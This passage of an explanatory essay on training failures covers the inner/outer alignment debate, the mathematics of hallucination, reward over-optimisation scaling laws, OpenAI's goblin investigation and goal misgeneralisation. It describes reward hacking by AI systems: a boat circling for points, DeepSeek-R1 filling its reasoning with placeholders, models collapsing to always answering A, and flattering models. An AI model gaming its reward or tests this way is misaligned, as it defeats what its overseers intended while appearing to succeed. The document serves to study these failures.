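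Wentworth pointed out that even unlimited data contain different cases in some proportion, and that this proportion matters. Two patients can have identical scans even though only one has cancer. Suppose that 60% of patients with a particular scan have cancer in the training data, but only 30% do in the hospital that uses the model. The best yes-or-no answer for that scan then differs between the training data and the hospital, however many scans the model has seen. Hubinger responded by defining the optimal policy, at least for reinforcement learning, in terms of the situations the model will actually face, which seems to repair the definition.

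After the discussion Wentworth added an amended version of his argument to the post:

outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ alignment

He accepted that Ngo and Hubinger's definitions divided the problem sensibly, though he found the names misleading. Under the amended version, the leaseholders' case is a generalisation error and the reward rule is not at fault. Together, the three conditions are enough for good behaviour, but not all of them are necessary, as the policy that scored 980 shows.

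The amended version seems clearly better for judging a training run, because it helps identify what to fix. The association should collect messages from leaseholders and leave the reward alone. That doesn't mean the run was to blame for the generalisation error, since people at the association also chose the messages.

### Errors that successful training produces

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give mathematical reasons to expect a language model to make some mistakes even if its training data are accurate and the optimiser works. These mistakes include *hallucinations*, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

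Their first result is about pretraining, in which a model p̂ learns to match the distribution p of its training text. They assume that this text contains no errors. Let V be the set of valid plausible texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

They then turn the model into a classifier. Its test consists half of real text and half of randomly chosen errors, and it accepts a text as valid if p̂ gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Call the share of the test it gets wrong err_iiv, for "is it valid". For any model,

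err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often real text and the model's own text fall among the texts that it accepts.

The proof considers two kinds of classifier mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid texts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of E that the classifier accepts cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of those errors. Real text falls among the rejected texts as often as the model's own text does, to within δ. The model's text there is either erroneous or valid, and the valid part has a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges into the bound.

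For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the classifier misclassified 15% of its test examples and δ were 1%, the model would make errors at least 28% of the time.

δ matters for malfunction because good optimisation tends to make it small, and a small δ forces the model to make errors where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Pretraining normally minimises the average of −log p̂(x), and if δ is not zero, making all the accepted texts slightly more or slightly less probable would lower that loss. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting its training documents, but it would not have learned the distribution of language, which is the purpose of pretraining. A perfect copy of the distribution would also avoid errors, but would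 need a prohibitive amount of data.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They build on an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of a sample that consists of things seen only once estimates how much remains unseen. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

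err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20%, δ at zero and 100 million examples, this comes to 18%. With one million examples it comes to only about 8%, so the round figure of 20% depends on a very large dataset.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later article in *Nature*, connects these errors with the decomposition. Unpredictable birthdays produce estimation error. Other mistakes come from approximation error. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a *trigram model*, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and the same sentence beginning with "He". In both cases its only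 input is "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however well its training goes.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. Developers use such scores to choose among data, methods and models, so the whole process partly optimises for them.

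The 2026 article compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

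Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. They compared ordinary answers with a simple precaution, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty tested. The experiment shows that the marking scheme can change which method looks better. They did not retrain any of the models, so it doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if developers trained with such tests in mind.

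*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a language model has no access to the world and cannot detect when its words lack support, so rewards can change its surface behaviour but cannot remove the cause. The 2026 results are evidence against the strong version of this claim. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they had some usable indication of their own uncertainty. But that indication was poor. With penalties of three or nine points and no precaution, every model scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

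Other researchers have accepted the diagnosis and looked for ways to encourage abstention. *I-CALM* (2026) does so without changing the base model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that an answer can be marked wrong for reasons other than guessing. It may repeat a common human misconception, or it may be a valid answer missing from the test's answer key.

None of these explanations requires a malfunction in the optimiser. A hallucinated birthday can come from a run that meets the standards of execution and optimisation, and the rate of such errors can be about what theory predicts for the data. The run still fails the standard of intention if the designers wanted a model that admitted when it did not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. This is compatible with the proof, which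 leads us to expect errors only from models that remain calibrated, meaning that their δ is small.

### A model that does not pursue its reward

So far, reaching the objective has meant getting a good score. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that it is a mistake to expect a well-trained model to *want* a good score as well. If he is right, the lack of that desire is not evidence that training failed.

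Turner compares the loss to a chisel. A loss can shape a model without describing the goal that the model should end up with, just as a chisel shapes a statue without looking like one. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats are useful because they lead the dog towards standing, even though the trainer doesn't want it to devote itself to lifting its paws or earning treats.

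The way training works supports at least part of this. The reward affects the model through updates to its parameters, and the network usually never receives the reward function itself. Engineers could delete the reward function after each update and restore it before the next, and the trained model would be the same. Turner also quotes the researcher Quintin Pope on GPT-3, a language model trained only to reduce prediction error. A user can easily get it to select examples that it will predict badly, which a system whose goal was low prediction error would not do.

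A model can come out of training without pursuing its reward and still be what its designers wanted. Turner goes further and thinks that trying to make a model pursue only its objective is unnecessary and very hard. He argues that people's values also developed from rewards in the brain without being aimed at those rewards.

Some models may still pursue reward. A forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's claim, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms these are. Turner's account of the updates can't settle this by itself, because an update that strengthens whatever led to reward could also strengthen an interest in reward, if the model already had one.

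Another answer is that designers can often ignore the distinction. Turner reports that Rohin Shah likens the view that training produces high-scoring models to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. Turner accepts the simpler view for chess, where a program can recognise a win exactly and rewarding wins works well. The simpler view is least reliable in cases like the leaseholders', where several policies earn the same reward and differ only later.

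Turner's objection also does not undermine the standard of optimisation. The policy of visiting everyone scores 1,000 in training whether or not anything inside the model represents points, and Wentworth's argument likewise depends only on scores. Turner rules out inferring from a model's motives that training failed.

But if the reward need not describe the goal, designers have to describe it somewhere else, or nobody could say what would count as failure. Turner recommends Hubinger's *training stories* for this, which state what sort of model the designers hope to produce and why they expect the procedure to produce it. Hubinger came to think that the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" had wrongly presumed one such story, in which designers find a good loss and then build a model that optimises for it. The housing association's story could be that the model will learn to read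 the line about tenancy and decide who pays, because the training messages require it to. Checking the messages before the run would have shown that they did not require this.

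## Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

One of the best-known examples of a faulty objective comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that researchers at the company trained an agent to increase its score because they assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

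Nothing suggests a fault in the code or the optimiser. The agent collected the points the researchers meant it to collect, and circling earned more of them than anyone could earn by completing the course normally. The run failed only when judged by what the researchers intended, as did the housing model that closed repair requests without repairing anything.

Designers use rewards like this because they give an untrained agent more to learn from. A reward of 1 for finishing the race and 0 for anything else would match the aim, but an untrained boat would hardly ever finish, so almost every attempt would score 0. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts replace rewards that are rarely earned with more frequent ones, which they usually find by trial and error.

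DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a reward of this kind and notes that they changed which policy was optimal. Designers can avoid this by giving each position on the course a value and rewarding the boat with the change in value whenever it moves. The boat then gains points for going forward and loses the same number for going back, so a full circle earns nothing, whereas the targets gave points again on every lap.

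Such a formula is harder to find for written answers. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes how, early in training, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 exploited imperfect rules about the format of its answers. Sometimes it filled the space meant for its reasoning with a placeholder such as "thinking process here".

### How a higher score can mean a worse result

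Many rewards are a reasonable guide to what designers want until training optimises for them too strongly. In *over-optimisation*, the *proxy reward* used in training keeps rising while the *true reward*, which measures what the designers want, peaks and then falls.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible replies to one prompt. The starting model gives a good reply (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as an impressive tone. If only the bad reply has this feature, the good, mediocre and bad replies get proxy rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

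As in the GPT-2 example, training weights a reply with proxy reward r by exp(r/λ), and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Strength of optimisation | Share of bad replies | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre replies with good ones. Once few mediocre replies remain, training can raise the proxy score much further only by replacing good replies with bad ones. Only about one in 50 of the starting model's replies is bad, so someone who tested the proxy on those replies might reasonably conclude that it worked.

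Over-optimisation differs from *overfitting*, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the two scores that diverge in overfitting measure the same thing on different data. Over-optimisation is a divergence between scores that measure different things, so engineers won't detect it by testing on held-back prompts if they score the answers with the proxy used in training.

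### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these choices, optimised language models against the smaller models' scores, and tracked how the gold score changed.

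They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. This leaves the parameters unchanged, but a larger n still puts more pressure on the proxy. The distance from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, is log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

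R_best-of-n = d(α − βd)

R_RL = d(α − β log d)

α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 and assumes a proxy score of 1.2d.

| Answers per question | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
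| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. The predictions were accurate, which is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted after all the results were in. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their other formula is weak near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

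Results for individual questions can differ considerably from the average. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would prefer the sponge answer, so even the gold score is only a substitute for human judgement.

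Random error in the proxy is probably not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy should be about 1 above average on the true reward. Raising the proxy score would therefore still raise the true reward, but by less. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

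### What later work has confirmed and changed

Other experiments show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so I wouldn't put much weight on the logarithm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows best-of-n accuracy rising and then falling on school mathematics problems. These problems have definite right answers, so the decline can't be an artefact of using one reward model to judge another.

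Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the quality of possible answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log n), and selecting it requires a KL divergence of about log n. A KL divergence of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).

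The data set another limit. If nobody has compared an answer with anything, the data give no reason to think it better than average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the gain cannot exceed what the best of those would provide. Putting the limits together gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful budget thus grows only with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

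To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so that case hardly distinguishes the two. A straight line in M explained only 57.1%. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and they used no human preferences. The formula is probably best used as a warning that more optimisation can't make up for missing data.

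A flawed proxy does not always lead to a peak and then a fall in actual performance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. For example, a proxy that gives every answer exactly five points too many still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm.

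Reward errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that a proxy reward that ranked the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible results at moderate KL divergence, even when it scored the rest wrongly.

Distance from the starting model is an unreliable warning. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of training, while accuracy on 84 held-back examples fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence from the starting model was only about 0.007 at step 45, although training software often reports KL per word or word fragment, so this figure may not be comparable with those above. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 examples, the model had lost 141 correct answers and gained 4. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and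 legal jargon.

### When the reward comes from a trained model

The boat's designers could have read the rule that awarded the points. Nobody can read a learned reward model like that, and the 2016 post warned that one might contain "unnatural" regions of high reward. A reward model is also a product of training, so we can apply the four standards to it separately. Suppose a reward model was trained on short answers, of which the longer ones were better, and a policy then learns to write extremely long ones.

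| Standard | Training the reward model | Training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Pass | Pass |
| Optimisation | Pass | Pass |
| Generalisation | Fail: it still rewards length where length no longer helps | Pass: it writes at length on new questions too |
| Intention | Fail | Fail |

A reward model can be trained on correct labels and still generalise badly from them. This fault is a generalisation error for the reward model and a specification error for the policy trained on its rewards. An engineer who looks only at the policy's training will say that the objective was wrong, while a colleague who built the reward model will say that it generalised badly, though they agree about what happened.

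Sometimes the labels are wrong as well. Gao and colleagues note that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, an error their experiment could not capture. If labellers prefer flattery, a reward model that favours it has learned correctly from the labels. (OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 is a well-known case of a flattering model.) One way to tell whether the reward model or the labels are at fault is to show the labellers the policy's highest-scoring answers. If the labellers dislike them, the reward model has scored unfamiliar answers wrongly. If only the designers dislike them, the problem lies in the labels or the instructions given to the labellers.

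An obvious way to fix a reward model that generalises badly is to retrain it with labels on the policy's new answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning peaks at d = 2.72 with a gold score of 1.36. Splitting that distance into two rounds would add 0.94, and going from two rounds to four would add another 0.94.

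*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that over-optimisation diminished from round to round, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains from repeated retraining diminish too. Retraining doesn't help when the labels themselves are wrong, since new labels from the same people under the same instructions will probably repeat the mistake.

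### Stopping before the optimum

In the best-of-n table, a team that stops at 147 answers gets a proxy score of 2.40, although 3.80 was available. The team has optimised the proxy poorly, but it has come closer to the intended result than a team that went on to 60,000 answers. Engineers who stop early are following good practice.

Designers can nominally remove the conflict by writing the restraint into the objective, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend heavily on the settings. One team could therefore stop training early on the plain reward, another could fully optimise a penalised reward, and both could end up with equally good models. Only the first team would fall short on its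 objective, because it stopped early as planned.

Engineers need a measure other than the proxy to know when to stop optimising. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows mathematically that an intermediate strength of selection can be best when the reward model is flawed, and the 2025 paper on inference-time reward hacking offers an algorithm called HedgeTune for finding that strength. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a training run when scores on separate tests indicate over-optimisation. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimising, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. It has not yet been shown to work on real training runs.

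All these methods need some evidence of the true reward. They also assume that the model behaves well at some point during training. Stopping early would probably not have helped in the boat race, because a boat with less training wouldn't have finished the course either.

### The goblin investigation

Separate tests don't help if none of them measures the behaviour that goes wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Unlike many faults, the habit didn't make a test score drop or a training measurement jump, either of which would have pointed engineers to a particular change. A single "little goblin" in an answer seemed harmless, and the pattern became obvious only over several generations of models.

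The company first saw it clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in their check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

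After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, the company looked again and found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained some of this, but not why the habit grew with each release. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

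This is good evidence that the reward favoured answers with creature words within the Nerdy setting, but it does not show whether the words themselves raised the scores. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the designers wanted to reward playfulness. Engineers could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in the same answers and scoring them again.

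The reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, but a third of the mentions came from outside it. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For example, if mentions rose from 100 to 300 per 10,000 answers with the instructions, they might have risen from 1 to 3 without them. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

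Reusing the model's own outputs could then strengthen the habit. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained creature words. The model began to use those words more often, and some of its answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which made it even more likely to use them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

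OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. But mentions rose again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. The company removed the reward that favoured goblins, filtered creature words out of the training data and added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit. Since it changed both the reward and the data, we cannot tell from its account how much each had contributed to the spread.

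### Whether the system did exactly what it was rewarded for

The boat earned points for hitting targets, and it hit them. People often say that systems in cases like these did exactly what they were rewarded for, which is nearly true here. "Exactly" goes beyond the evidence, because OpenAI showed only that circling scored higher than playing normally, and an even stranger route might have scored higher still. The reward also did not take into account whether the boat caught fire.

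The claim is weaker for goblins in the Nerdy setting. The reward made creature words more likely, but a playful answer without creatures could presumably have scored well too. The audit found no advantage for creature words in nearly a quarter of the datasets. To explain why the model settled on goblins in particular, we would also need to know what it already tended to write and which answers it happened to try.

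If "rewarded" refers to the Nerdy reward, the claim is false for responses without the Nerdy instructions, because that reward never scored them. The claim can be defended for supervised fine-tuning, whose objective is to imitate the examples, because some of those examples contained goblins. But this doesn't explain how the habit spread during reinforcement learning from responses the reward had scored to responses it hadn't.

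This difference affects how each problem can be fixed. Changing the points would probably have stopped the boat from circling, because the points rewarded circling. Correcting the Nerdy reward would not have removed the goblins already in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

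## What the training data leave undecided

The inspector's rule in the housing case had none of the faults of the boat's points or the Nerdy reward, but the model still learned to send tradespeople to leaseholders. Correct feedback could not prevent this, because policies are scored only on the situations included in training.

If two policies take the same action in every training situation, any rule for scoring actions gives them the same total. Neither a more careful inspector nor more messages from tenants would have helped the association. Inductive bias and chance determine which policy the run produces. Evolution leaves a similar ambiguity, since a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing eats well wherever nearly all such things are flies.

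### Definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation got its name in 2022. That year, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues) reported the first demonstrations, taking the name from Shah and colleagues. Under its definition, which applies to reinforcement learning, a policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in an environment that differs from training but still acts in a goal-directed way.

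They decide whether behaviour counts as goal-directed by comparing two explanations of it. Let τ be a record of what the system observed and did.

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

In the first line, R is a possible goal, p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would behave as recorded, and η(R) is how plausible that goal seemed beforehand. The second line gives the corresponding total for "devices", policies that nobody has optimised for any goal. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first total is larger on average.

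Suppose a game-playing agent runs past a coin to the wall at the right-hand end, and a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent's goal is to get the coin or to reach the end. A system that wanted the coin would behave this way 5% of the time, and one that wanted to reach the end would do so 90% of the time, which averages to 47.5%. If unoptimised policies would do so only 1% of the time, the researcher would conclude that the agent is goal-directed, and that the probability that its goal is to reach the end is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. These conclusions depend on which goals and unoptimised policies the researcher thought to include.

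Shah and colleagues use a definition that applies to any learning system. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, it also requires the model to be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

A failure can be worse when the agent keeps its capabilities, as one of DeepMind's agents shows. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot past every obstacle and kept losing points, although it could observe the penalties. This was worse than getting stuck, because an agent that stood still would usually have scored 0 or 1.

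*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, gives a formal version that rests on two properties. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both under every set of conditions used in training. The objectives *diverge substantially* if, under some other set of conditions, every policy optimal for one of them does very badly on the training objective.

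The leaseholders' case meets both conditions. When all the messages come from tenants, the same policies are optimal whether the association pays for right decisions or for visits. If all 1,000 messages came from leaseholders, a policy of always visiting would score −1,000 under the inspector's rule, although a score of +1,000 was possible.

Under this definition, an agent misgeneralises if it is optimal for the training objective during training, but under new conditions is optimal for some other objective and does very badly on the training objective. This is stricter than the 2022 definitions, since hardly any trained model is exactly optimal for any objective.

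Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma about training strategies that may produce any agent that is optimal in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges substantially from it, such a strategy may produce an agent that misgeneralises.

One example is a model trained to judge whether code is correct. Suppose an engineer labels every training example correctly, but would miss some subtle bugs that the examples do not include. The policies "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then earn the same reward throughout training. A model that learns the second policy will later approve code with those bugs, even if it can detect them. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern that the model can learn, the second policy earns more reward than the first. The fault is then in the feedback,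 and every fully capable agent will copy the engineer.

The lemma nearly restates its main assumption. If a strategy may produce any of the agents that do best in training, and some of those agents are bad, it may produce a bad one. The lemma is useful mainly because it shows that designers must either remove the ambiguity or use a procedure that favours some agents over others even though all of them behave alike in training.

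### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The software generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of each level, next to a wall. For the test, they put it in a random place that the agent could reach.

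The trained agents still handled the obstacles competently, but with several random seeds they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct in every level during training. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same amount, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The coin still had some effect on the agents' behaviour. The researchers calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and the real agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that. Further tests suggested that the agents were heading right rather than looking for a wall. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, so saying that the network had learned one wrong goal would be too simple.

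The researchers then placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. This made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more variation helped further. With 2% of levels changed, an agent that always runs right and never dies still collects the coin in at least 98% of the training levels, so its average reward is at least 9.8 out of 10. A difference of at most 0.2 was enough to change what most agents learned, although it would be hard to see on a chart of the training score.

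Small differences in the training data are not always enough to teach the intended goal. In another experiment, agents had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. They learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

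Shah and colleagues found a similar failure outside games. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it evaluated expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had exactly two unknown values, and the model asked the user for both before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When an expression had no unknowns, it often asked a needless question first, such as "What's 6?" when the task was to add 6 and 2.

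The examples in Gopher's prompt fitted both "ask for whatever you need" and "always ask something before you answer". Gopher learned from them without any change to its parameters, so the problem does not depend on gradient descent. However, the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, which ruled out the second rule.

### How training history affects the goal

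The 2022 experiments showed that agents can learn the wrong goal, but gave less evidence about which wrong goal to expect. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this question systematically in small mazes. An agent earned a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Training on red crosses alone leaves open whether the goal is red things or crosses.

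They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object. This gave 108 agents. They tested every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts.

An agent in an unfamiliar situation might have chosen erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and modelled its choices as

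P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Under this formula, when one object scores one point higher than the other, an agent chooses it 73% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object an agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were correct in 89.73% of cases. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although no reward had depended on such a choice.

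Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked them. When both goals were red, the agent came to value red more strongly and learned less about the second goal's shape. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

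Agents do not always favour shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. An inductive bias found in one set of mazes may not hold in another with different colours, shapes and training.

Brown and Young also developed a way to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, by simulating how strongly the agent comes to value each feature. They report that the method works well, even for kinds of training sequence not used to develop it. The experiments are deliberately simple, and the same rules may not apply to a large language model. But the results suggest that how an agent settles a question its training data leave undecided can be predictable.

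### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar created the same kind of ambiguity for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models to answer them. In one version the right answer was always option A, while in the other it could be any of four options. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers in random positions.

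Every reward was correct in both versions, but a model trained on the first version could get full reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26% to 94%. Always choosing A would give an accuracy of about 25%.

Other models learned from the same questions without collapsing. The larger models in the Qwen2.5 family stayed accurate and did not choose A especially often. The data and reward were the same, so the difference must have come from the models or how they responded to training. Size alone does not explain it, since some smaller models outside that family also resisted collapse better than others.

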